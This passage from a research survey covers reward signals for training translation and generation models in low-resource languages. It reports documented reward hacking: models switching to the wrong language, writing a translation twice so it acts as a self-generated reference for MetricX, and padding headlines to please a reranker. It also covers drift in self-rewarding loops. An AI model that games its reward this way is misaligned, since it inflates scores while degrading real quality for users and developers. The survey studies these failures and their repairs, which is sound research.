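A correlation also describes only the outputs on which it was measured. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking with this in mind. A score counts as a reasonable stand-in for quality if the two correlate on the original model's outputs, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the score leaves true quality lower than it was at the start. They prove a limit on the damage. With $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ as the changes in average quality and score, in standard deviations,

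$$\Delta q \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta s - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

$\chi^2$ measures how much the trained model's outputs differ from the original model's. For best-of-8 with normally distributed scores, $\Delta s$ is 1.42 and $\chi^2$ is 3.27, so the right-hand side is positive only if $r$ is above about 0.62. Selection may still help at a lower correlation, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. Few QE metrics are likely to reach 0.62 among translations of the same sentence. In Swahili, for example, Kovacs and colleagues measured a rank correlation of only 0.17 for MetricX-QE.

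Training can move a model much further than selection does. If the original model answers in a neighbouring language once in 1,000 times and the trained model does so half the time, that change alone raises $\chi^2$ to about 250, which makes the guarantee worthless. The correlation measured beforehand wouldn't have revealed the danger, because a test set of 1,000 outputs would have contained about one such answer.

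The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chat model against a small reward model without a penalty, its average score from a larger reward model fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With a penalty, the score rose only slightly, to 16.8 with the standard version and 16.9 with one based on $\chi^2$. The researchers used the larger model's scores to find the best penalty strength. In a low-resource language, a developer would need native speakers' ratings for that.

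### Early cases in translation

Similar failures appeared in translation before 2026. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models write eight translations of each sentence, then fine-tuned the models on the translations that a QE metric scored highest, repeating this for 10 or 20 rounds. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, the metric gave a correct English translation 2.84, but gave a German translation 4.58 and an English version with an added list of drinking advice 5.60. Errors like these were rare at first but could spread rapidly late in training.

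The worst results came from what He and colleagues call their low-resource setting, translation between Ukrainian and English or Czech with only 200,000 sentence pairs for the initial training. A model based on NLLB, a translation system for 200 languages, gained 2.4 points on COMET but lost 18.0 on BLEURT. The researchers found severe wrong-language errors in its output that COMET had largely missed. When they excluded translations in the wrong language or of implausible length, BLEURT rose by 6.6 points instead.

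A flawed metric doesn't always ruin training. With the same metric and languages, a model based on Llama 2 gained 11.0 BLEURT points without any exclusions. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as the metric, perhaps because some models produce more of the outputs that the metric scores too highly.

### Training on quality estimation alone

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the problem in *Mending the Holes*. Their method, WALAR, trains a translation model without human translations, which makes it attractive for languages that have few. The base reward is MetricX-24, used as a QE metric, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). The team trained models with GRPO on 254,000 sentences in 1,016 translation directions, sampling eight translations per sentence.

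The table shows how training with different rewards affected LLaMAX3-8B, an open model that covers about 100 languages. spBLEU counts the word fragments, and short sequences of them, that a translation shares with a human reference. The spBLEU and xCOMET figures are for translation from seven widely used languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili, into other languages. A translation in the wrong language received the lowest possible xCOMET score.

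| Reward | Wrong language | spBLEU | xCOMET | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 15.73 | 65.73 | 83 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 1.47 | 0.01 | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 12.38 | 70.84 | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment (WALAR) | 4.44% | 18.11 | 70.25 | 65 |

The human references averaged 62 tokens.

GRPO helps explain how a minority of wrong-language outputs could become the majority. If the 7.67% had been spread evenly, 47% of groups of eight would have contained at least one at the start of training. Suppose one wrong-language translation slightly outscores seven others that all have the same score. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, that translation gets an advantage of about 2.6 however small its lead, and training makes similar outputs more likely. GRPO compares translations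 only within their group, so once all eight are in the wrong language, the reward no longer pushes the model back towards the right one. Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight of 0.01 was evidently too low to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues found five kinds of failure during training:

| Failure | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | a translation into another language | Portuguese instead of Spanish, with a MetricX score of −1.85 |
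| Non-translation | a paraphrase in the source language | English instead of Chinese, with a score of −0.66 |
| Over-translation | content that the source lacks | a remark about antibiotics added to a Spanish sentence on tuberculosis, with a score of −3.11 |
| Under-translation | a translation that omits essential content | – |
| Self-generated reference | the same translation twice | every output of a model with 0.5 billion parameters |

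A MetricX score of −0.66 corresponds to less than one minor error, even though the text is not a translation. The metric takes only the source and the output as input, which does not specify the language the user requested.

A model can exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation twice, so that the second copy acts as a self-generated reference. The metric works with or without a human reference, and when there is one, the program appends it to the source and translation. The second copy sits where that reference would go and matches the first perfectly. This exploit appeared only in a preliminary experiment with a very small model, not in models with 8 billion parameters.

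### A language check and word alignment

WALAR's full reward for a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GlotLID, which recognises over 1,600 languages, performs the language check. $F$ measures how well the words of the source and translation match. A multilingual model represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and two words count as aligned if their representations are similar enough in both directions. If $P$ is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and $R$ is the same number divided by the number of words in the source, then

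$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a source has 10 words and 8 of them align with a 10-word translation. $P$ and $R$ are both 0.8, so $F$ is 0.8 and adds 16 points to the reward. If the model pads the translation to 20 words without adding any matches, $P$ falls to 0.4 and the bonus drops to about 10.7. The padded version then earns a higher reward only if its MetricX score is better by more than 5.3 points.

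The new term also has a weakness, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues therefore use a second tool to find and mask passages in another language before calculating the alignment, which is why the formula has $y'$ instead of $y$.

The language check solved the wrong-language problem and xCOMET rose from 65.73 to 70.84, but spBLEU fell to 12.38, below the starting model's 15.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation. Average length only partly supports this explanation, since the model's translations were longer than the references but slightly shorter than before training. The model may have paraphrased more freely as well as adding content, and paraphrase lowers spBLEU even when the translation is correct.

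Word alignment raised spBLEU to 18.11, left xCOMET almost unchanged, and brought the average length to 65 tokens, close to that of the references. It may favour word-for-word translation, which would increase overlap with a reference but could produce translationese. The published comparisons don't test for that.

The weight on word alignment matters too. Without that term, the model had the best MetricX score on the validation set but the lowest spBLEU, at 12.88. As the weight rose to 20, spBLEU climbed steadily to 19.71 while MetricX worsened. At 25, all metrics declined. A developer who chose the weight by MetricX would have left word alignment out.

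### Did WALAR improve the translations?

Several of Liu and colleagues' tests are closely related to the reward. The results are averages over more than a thousand translation directions, except where the table lists a specific one. The MetricX and xCOMET scores cover only the languages those metrics support.

| Test | Before WALAR | After WALAR | Connection to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | −7.42 | −5.40 | same model, now given a human reference |
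| xCOMET | 64.97 | 71.34 | another learned metric |
| Right language, into Swahili | 83% | nearly 100% | same language identifier |
| spBLEU | 17.27 | 19.49 | not in the reward, but used to choose the training directions and the weight of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 57.25 | 67.03 | not in the reward |
| Human raters, English to Kannada | preferred in 10% | preferred in 51% | none |
| Human raters, Azerbaijani to Portuguese | preferred in 24% | preferred in 42% | none |

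In the other human comparisons, the two translations tied. The Kannada result is the most relevant to low-resource languages because raters judged text the model had written in Kannada, an Indian language with relatively little data, whereas in the other direction they judged Portuguese. The raters compared WALAR only with the starting model, so their ratings do not show whether the drop in spBLEU after the language check alone reflected worse translations.

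Liu and colleagues also tested a milder use of the WALAR reward than reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on these. This raised spBLEU by 1.55 points and MetricX by 0.72, while reinforcement learning raised them by 2.22 and 2.02. How much better reinforcement learning looks therefore depends on the metric. It improved spBLEU, a string-matching metric, 1.4 times as much as the milder method did, but it improved MetricX, which the model was optimising, 2.8 times as much. Some of the extra MetricX gain is probably inflation, though fewer wrong-language outputs could also have contributed.

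The gains extended to target languages absent from WALAR's training data. But its training excluded languages that MetricX doesn't support, which ruled out most languages with virtually no text. A developer could add GlotLID's check for many of those languages, but would still have no base metric trained on them.

### Similarity of meaning as a reward in Tibetan

A reward can also be computed by comparing meanings directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate from Chinese into Tibetan. An encoder adapted to both languages represented the model's output and a human reference, and the reward depended on the similarity $c$ between the two representations. The reward was zero when $c$ was below a threshold $\tau$ and $(c-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ when it was above.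 They set $\tau$ at roughly the level the model had reached before reinforcement learning. A separate term rewarded output written only in Tibetan script.

The model was trained first on 5,000 translation pairs, then with GRPO on about 90,000 more, with eight samples per prompt. BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference, rose from 0.395 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1. Semantic similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.716, but that is what the reward measures.

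Ordinary supervised training on all of the same data did better than reinforcement learning, with a BLEU of 0.601 and a similarity of 0.828. Imitating the references therefore raised the measure used as the reward more than optimising it did. GPT-5.2, as judge, also preferred the supervised translations, by 59.2% to 33.5%. The reinforcement-trained model kept more of its ability in Chinese, though, averaging 47.0 on a reading test against the supervised model's 41.8.

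The order reversed on Tibetan headline writing, where an output can be good in many ways. GPT-5.2 preferred the reinforcement-trained model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%, even though they overlapped less with the references. No Tibetan speakers rated the outputs for either task, so it's unclear whether readers would agree.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward that combined BLEU, semantic similarity and the script check. With it, the model's similarity score reached 0.618. Without the script check, the score was only 0.231, because the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. A script check takes little compute and works well in Tibetan, but it couldn't tell Marathi from Hindi, which share a script, and it would miss many Russian outputs in a test of Kazakh.

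This reward needs a reference, which limits its use where translations are scarce. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the Tibetan experiment with the Chinese source in place of the Tibetan reference. BLEU was almost the same (0.4523 compared with 0.4519). But they had trained the encoder on Tibetan–Chinese image captions from the same collection as the task, so it may be much less accurate on other kinds of text.

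### A relevance score that rewarded length

Su and colleagues ran their main experiment in Thai. Thai has far more text than Tibetan, but their base model, SmolLM3-3B, supported it poorly. The model had to write Thai headlines for Chinese news articles. They first taught it the format with 10,000 Chinese–Thai pairs, then trained it with GRPO on 100,000 Chinese articles that had no Thai headlines.

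The reward came from a reranker, a model built to decide whether a search result is relevant to a query. The program gave the reranker the article as the query and the headline as the result, and the reward was the probability that it answered "yes". Long headlines can mention more of the article, so they tend to seem more relevant. When training used only this score and a check that the headlines were in Thai, they grew to an average of 867 characters, compared with 162 in the references.

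The researchers then added two penalties:

$$r = g\,\max\big(r_{\text{rank}} - 0.20\,p_{\text{len}} - 0.05\,p_{\text{rep}},\ 0\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{rank}}$ is the reranker's probability, $g$ is 0 if the output fails the Thai check and 1 otherwise, and $p_{\text{rep}}$ penalises repeated phrases. The length penalty $p_{\text{len}}$ starts when an output reaches 2.5 times its batch's median length and hits its maximum at five times the median.

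Headlines still averaged 532 characters, probably because the penalty is relative to the median. If all the headlines in a batch grow together, the median grows too, and none is long enough to be penalized. A fixed limit based on the source cut the average to 180 characters, but the LLM judge's average score for content and style fell from 2.30 to 1.44. Changing the version of GRPO didn't solve the length problem, since headlines then averaged 709 characters, so the main problem was the reward.

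Su and colleagues accepted some reward hacking, then repaired the style with one more round of supervised training on the original 10,000 pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the final model's headlines over those of the initial supervised model in 72.3% of 5,000 comparisons. This comparison didn't use the reranker's own score, which would have favoured long headlines. But the initial model didn't receive the extra supervised round, and no Thai speakers rated the headlines.

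They also tried a general-purpose embedding model as the reward for Thai. It encouraged less padding, because extra text doesn't necessarily make an output more similar to a fixed target. However, its scores fell within a narrow band, and it distinguished good headlines from bad ones less clearly than the reranker did.

### Combining several rewards

TranslateGemma, a family of translation models from Google, combines five rewards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), these are:

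- MetricX-24 as a QE metric
- AutoMQM, a model that marks individual translation errors
- chrF, calculated against machine-generated references
- an LLM judge that marks phrases a native speaker wouldn't write
- a general reward model that also covers tasks such as reasoning and following instructions

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge score particular parts of a translation, while MetricX and chrF score the whole. To combine these scores, the developers calculate an advantage for the whole translation, apply it to every token, and add a separate advantage for the tokens in each marked passage. They then normalise the totals across the training batch. If a Swahili translation is accurate apart from one unnatural phrase, training can discourage that phrase more strongly than the rest.

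The listed rewards are less independent than they appear. The developers made most of the machine-generated references by sampling 128 translations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and selecting the best with MetricX, so MetricX also influences the chrF reward. The naturalness judge is the model being trained, as it was before reinforcement learning, so it may miss unnatural phrases that it tends to write.

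Professional translators marked errors in the results. Lower scores are better, and both models have 27 billion parameters:

| Direction | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

The improvements in Marathi and Swahili are some of the best evidence from human evaluation that a model trained partly on automatic rewards can improve in these languages. But automatic scores missed at least one failure. MetricX scores improved in all 55 translation directions on a separate test, while the translators found that Japanese-to-English had got worse, mainly because of mistranslated names.

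These ratings compare Gemma 3 with the finished model, which had also received supervised training on human and Gemini translations, so they don't isolate the effect of the five rewards. For many lower-resource languages, the developers added human translations from two collections, SMOL and GATITOS, but used them only in supervised training. In languages covered only by those collections, any improvement came from supervised training or carried over from training on the rewards in other languages.

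## Do self-rewarding loops improve a low-resource language or drift?

Two rounds of self-rewarding training have improved models in Bengali, Swahili and Thai, according to LLM judges, but the gains were smallest in Swahili, which has the least data of the three. No published study appears to have run such a loop in a low-resource language for long enough to show whether it drifts. In English, a model that trained on its own labels for five rounds ended up performing much worse than when it started.

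### The loop, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written English examples of how to answer a prompt and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
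3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on all the pairs.

The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round, so its scoring changes along with its writing. The loop is meant to improve both.

Over the two rounds that Yuan and colleagues ran, the model improved at both answering prompts and judging answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its own judgments matched human rankings on 78.7% of pairs at the start and 81.7% at the end. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions by a growing margin.

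The average answer became 42% longer in the first round and another 64% longer in the second. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the higher win rate, and they leave open whether the loop leads to reward hacking.

### One model, one set of gaps

In a low-resource language, the judge is likely to miss the writer's mistakes because both are the same model. M-GATE's grammar test, for example, uses *kana* for "eat" where Fijian requires *kania*. A model that hasn't learned when to use each form may write *kana* in all four answers, so no pair will contain the right form for it to learn from. If one answer happens to contain *kania*, the judge has no basis for scoring it higher, so the label will depend on something else, such as length.

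A loop can still help with things the model half knows. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, studies an extreme case in which the reward is simply the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. If training maximises this reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the previous round's model, the best possible result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

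where $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in round $t$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds between two answers are squared in every round. A model that writes the correct form of a word 60% of the time would write it 96% of the time after three rounds. One that starts at 40% would end at 4%.

A model prompted to judge answers uses more than the raw probability it assigns to them, and it can often identify a good answer that it would rarely write. But the weaker a model is in a language, the less its judgments can add to what it already tends to write.

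### Selection over several rounds

A simple illustration shows how a small bias adds up. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

$$s = w_q\,q + w_t\,t + e$$

where $q$ is quality, $t$ is how translated the wording sounds, and $e$ is random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Quality and style are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. In each round the program keeps the best of $n$ answers, and the next model's average answer matches the ones it kept. If the spread of answers stays the same, the changes after $k$ rounds are

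$$\Delta q = \frac{k\,m_n\,w_q}{\sqrt{w_q^2+w_t^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \Delta t = \frac{k\,m_n\,w_t}{\sqrt{w_q^2+w_t^2+\sigma^2}}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four answers. After three rounds, the results in standard deviations are:

| Judge | Quality | Translated style |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.9 on quality and 0.3 on style | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| The same weights, with random error of 2 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
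| Weights 0.3 on quality and 0.9 on style | +1.0 | +2.9 |

Random error slows both changes but leaves their ratio at three to one. A finite set of noisy labels will favor one direction by chance, but that direction varies between rounds. After nine rounds, random shifts of equal size typically add up to about three times a single shift, whereas shifts from a constant bias add up to nine times.

The first judge in the table has scores that correlate with quality at 0.95, higher than any judge measured in a low-resource language. It still makes the text sound more translated in every round. Whether readers would be better off after three rounds depends on how much they dislike that style.

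The assumption of a constant spread matters too. Suppose the model's answers become almost equally good, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2, while style varies as much as before. With the same weights and no random error, one more round adds only 0.1 to quality but 0.9 to translated style. The same judge can therefore be useful in early rounds and harmful in later ones.

### Preferring answers translated from English

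Multilingual loops are meant to get around the judge's weakness by using English. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses no judge. It assumes that a model answers better in its dominant language and that the answer remains better after translation.

For a Swahili prompt, the model writes one answer directly in Swahili. It also answers the English version of the prompt and translates that answer into Swahili. The translated answer is always labeled as preferred. For the English prompt, the original English answer is preferred over one translated from another language. The model then trains on all the pairs with DPO and an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers, and the process repeats.

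Yang and colleagues ran two rounds with Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 14.7% to 20.9% in the first round but only to 22.2% in the second, when the rates for Spanish and German fell slightly.

To check the assumption, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs in each language. It agreed with the label 79% of the time in Japanese and 74% in Russian, but only 57% in Spanish. The assumption held best in the languages where Llama 3 was weakest, partly because it often answered Japanese and Russian prompts in the wrong language. Once training had largely corrected this, the labels became much less accurate in Japanese.

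The rule will also fail if the model translates badly into a language, or if its English answer to a question about local matters is wrong. When the two kinds of answer are close in quality, the labels contain almost no information about quality, but every label still favours the translated text. In English, the labels always favour the untranslated answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that language models translate more naturally than older systems. They also argue that the risk of translationese distorting their results is limited because their model translated its own training answers, whereas multilingual test sets are machine translations of English ones. The second argument is about whether the test was fair, not whether the answers sound natural. They list translation artefacts among the method's limitations.

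The best evidence for the method comes from mathematics, where answer keys were used instead of the judge to score responses. After one round of training in the five main languages, accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Japanese and Chinese. None of these was in the training data, so translated wording can't explain the gain. The result shows that the model reasoned better in these languages, but not that its writing in them improved.

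### Scoring answers with English preferences

The same team later proposed a method that compares several answers in the target language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started from a Llama 3 8B model that had already trained on English preferences. For each prompt the model writes ten answers, and the reward for an answer $y$ is

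$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the prompt with an instruction to answer in a language such as Swahili. $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before its English preference training, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The ratio measures how much preference training has raised the answer's probability, and the last term penalises length. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair for DPO.

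This method assumes that training on English preferences also raises the probability of better answers in Swahili. That assumption can fail, as it can for any reward model trained on English, if the model understands little Swahili or if Swahili speakers prefer different answers than English speakers do.

GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 61% to 69% of pairs in Spanish, Russian, German and French. When the prompt was in the target language instead of English, agreement dropped to between 54% and 57%. When the answers were translated into English before scoring, agreement was no better than chance. Yang and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the labels in Bengali, Swahili or Thai.

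They did run the full loop in those languages, as they had with the earlier method. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo at the start and after each of two rounds:

| Language | Answers translated from English | English preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.1% → 4.1% → 4.5% | 4.4% → 10.2% → 14.1% |
| Swahili | 1.0% → 1.2% → 2.1% | 3.4% → 5.0% → 6.3% |
| Thai | 2.8% → 23.3% → 28.1% | 14.2% → 27.8% → 29.6% |
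| English | 35.1% → 38.2% → 39.3% | 17.4% → 24.5% → 32.1% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the starting models and the judges differ. GPT-4o judged the first method and GPT-4 the second. For the first method's starting model, the choice of judge alone changed the English win rate from 24.9% to 35.1%.

Every figure rose in both rounds, so there is no sign of decline yet. But Swahili, the only one of the three languages below class 3 in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, gained only 1.1 points with one method and 2.9 with the other. Using Google Translate instead of the model's own translations raised the first method's final Swahili figure to 3.5%, which suggests that poor translation was part of the problem. Most of the gain in Thai came in the first round, perhaps because the model stopped answering Thai prompts in English.

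Longer responses probably account for some of the second method's gains. In its five main languages, the average win rate rose by 12.7 points over two rounds, but by only 6.0 after a correction for length. Yang and colleagues report only uncorrected figures for Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Neither study reports ratings by native speakers, so apart from the mathematics results, the evidence of improvement in these three languages comes from GPT models' judgments.

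### Early signs of drift in multilingual loops

Drift is also easiest to see in length. In the second method's main languages, average length rose from 1,695 to 2,024 and then 2,255, despite the penalty. Without the penalty, it reached 2,474 after one round. The unpenalised version had a higher ordinary win rate than the penalised one (23.1% compared with 21.9%) but a lower length-corrected win rate (14.3% compared with 16.5%). A developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would have chosen the version that drifted more.

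The choice of reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also mattered. In the second round, Yang and colleagues replaced the original reference with the model from the first round. Answers grew longer, and the corrected win rate fell from 18.2% to 16.7%. They suggest that a moving reference lets the model's changing preferences influence the reward, so features such as length can reinforce themselves.

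The study also repeated the earlier method from the new starting model, and performance declined in most languages in the second round. That fits the idea that preferring translated answers works until the quality gap closes, although the study doesn't establish the cause. All of this evidence comes from Spanish, Russian, German, French and English, which have plenty of data.

### Five rounds in English

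The longest run is in English only. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters on labels the models generated themselves. They tested the models on five sets of science, common sense and mathematics questions, all with answer keys. The models were too small to judge well from a prompt, so the reward was again a ratio of probabilities between the current model and the original one. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

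| Model and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, itself | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3, itself with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama 2, itself | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, itself with CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, external reward model | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | – | – | – |

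Llama 3 still seemed to be performing well after two rounds, but the worst losses came in the fourth and fifth. The multilingual studies stopped after two rounds, so two good rounds in Bengali are weak evidence of how the model would perform after a sixth.

Llama 2 may be a better guide to what would happen in a low-resource language, because it started with less of the relevant knowledge. It got worse immediately when trained on its own labels. The same repeated training raised its accuracy by 10 points when the labels came from an external reward model that also had access to the correct answers, so the decline came from the model's own labels rather than the repetition. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because weak reasoning in English is different from weak knowledge of a language.

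Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to bias that accumulates in the reward, but their figures suggest that noise is at least partly responsible. When the models from two successive rounds ranked the same five answers, the average Kendall's tau was −0.22 at first and −0.08 a round later, so the rankings were close to unrelated. The Spearman correlations reported for the same rankings are 0.36 and 0.50, which are incompatible with those tau values. On either measure, the model's preferences changed considerably between rounds, whereas a steady bias would have kept them more stable. Noise may do more damage in a real network than in the illustration above, because each update can also disturb abilities unrelated to the label.

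### Consistency as a safeguard

CREAM, which stands for consistency-regularised self-rewarding, makes use of these changes. The current model and the previous one each rank the answers to a prompt, and the program calculates Kendall's tau between the rankings. It averages tau over all the prompts and converts the result to a consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$. The loss then mixes each pair with its reverse:

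$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

where $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the pair labels $y_w$ as better. The loss is lowest when the model prefers the labelled winner with probability $C$. With a rate of 0.9, training aims for a strong preference, and with a rate of 0.5 it aims for none.

With CREAM, Llama 3 peaked in the third round and then lost only one point. It is less clear what caused the early gains. Accuracy rose in the first round even though the reported rate was 0.39, which meant the loss favoured the answer the model had ranked last.

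This safeguard handles noise better than bias. If a model ranks translated Swahili higher in every round, its rankings agree, $C$ is close to 1, and CREAM trains on the biased labels at almost full strength. Averaging over all prompts is also a problem in multilingual training. If half the prompts are in English with a rate of 0.95 and half are in Swahili with a rate of 0.5, the program uses about 0.73 for both, which gives the Swahili labels too much weight and the English ones too little. Using a separate rate for each language would avoid this.

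Over repeated rounds of judging, a model's verdicts can keep becoming more consistent across languages after their accuracy has peaked. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a model judge the same answer in several languages, then showed the model its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asked it to judge again, without changing its weights. On a causal reasoning test in 11 languages, including Quechua and Haitian Creole, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 58.6% to 63.4% (guessing would score 50%). Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but agreement between languages kept rising through the fifth. Fu and Lu suggest using the revised verdicts as training data. A developer who did so and stopped when agreement levelled off would have gone past the most accurate round.

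*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another variant, Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model to judge responses as well as write them. The model also evaluates its own judgments, and the better ones become training data. The reasoning is that a judge that stops improving will eventually encourage reward hacking. In a low-resource language, however, the model has the same gaps whether it is writing responses, judging them, or evaluating its judgments.

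### Collapse from self-generated data

Training on a model's own output can reduce the variety of its language even if the judge has no bias. Suppose a Swahili idiom appears in one answer out of 2,000, and a round of training uses 1,000 answers. The chance that none of them contains the idiom is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 61\%$$

If developers trained a new model only on those answers, the idiom would be missing from its training data, and so from the answers used to train the next model. Researchers call the eventual result model collapse, in which rare forms disappear first and later outputs become narrow or degraded.

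Each round of a self-rewarding loop continues training the same weights, so an idiom doesn't vanish just because one round's data lacks it. But selection can speed up the loss, since judges tend to give higher scores to wording they can easily predict. Lost idioms would be harder to restore in a low-resource language because there is less human text to draw on.

Two surveys treat drift as a serious risk. *Deep Research* (2025) lists drift, reward hacking and self-reinforcing errors as problems that can accumulate until training collapses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that systematic biases may grow when one model both writes and judges. Neither reports measurements from a low-resource language. Such measurements would need to track the variety of a model's vocabulary as well as its win rate, because a judge could score each answer highly even as the answers became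 more alike.

### Anchors outside the loop

Some methods let a model learn from its own output but keep part of the reward fixed. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), translation models from the NLLB family translated text into another language and back, and learned from how well they recovered the original. The languages included Wolof, Friulian (spoken in north-eastern Italy) and Central Aymara (spoken in the Andes), which all have far less data than Bengali or Thai.

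Models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters both improved on chrF++, measured against human translations of text unlike their training data. The original text doesn't change as the model learns, so the reward can't drift along with the model's preferences. A model could still get a high reward for translations that only it can decode, but its overlap with independent human translations would then be unlikely to rise. chrF++ is a weak test of style, so the result doesn't show whether the translations sound natural.

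In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started from a model already trained extensively on Norwegian text. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and a fixed judge that wrote poor Norwegian scored them with the help of an English reference answer. The model trained only on its own answers. Five native speakers compared its fluency with that of the same base model fine-tuned on machine-translated answers, and they preferred the model trained on its own answers in 67.5% of comparisons.

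The judge had little disfluent text to select because nearly all the answers were already fluent. This is the opposite of a method that makes a translated answer the winner of every pair. But the judge never changed, so this was not a self-rewarding loop. Norwegian also had enough text to produce a fluent model, unlike many low-resource languages.

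## How can a reward signal be checked and repaired with few native speakers?

A few hundred judgments by native speakers can show whether a reward signal is more accurate than guessing and whether its errors mostly favour one kind of answer. That is too few to detect rare failures or small differences between model judges. Automatic tests and repairs help with some known errors, but adding more model judges does little to correct errors they share.

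### What 200 labelled pairs can show

If a judge agrees with speakers on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An agreement rate of 70% between a model and human judges is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human choices in nearly 40,000 comparisons of language models' answers. At 70% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 points with 200 pairs of answers and 4.5 points with 400.

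A sample of 200 pairs is therefore enough to distinguish a judge with 70% agreement from random guessing, but not from a judge with 74% agreement. To compare two judges, a developer should run both on the same pairs. If their verdicts differ on 20% of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 6 points, compared with 9 points for separate samples of 200.

The pairs on which the judge and the speakers disagree are worth reading most closely. At 70% agreement, a sample of 200 pairs has 60 disagreements. If the judge chose the longer answer in 40 of those 60, its true rate of choosing the longer answer when it disagrees with the speakers is probably between 54% and 77%. If its errors were random, that rate would be about half, unless the speakers themselves tend to prefer long or short answers. A small sample can therefore reveal a strong bias.

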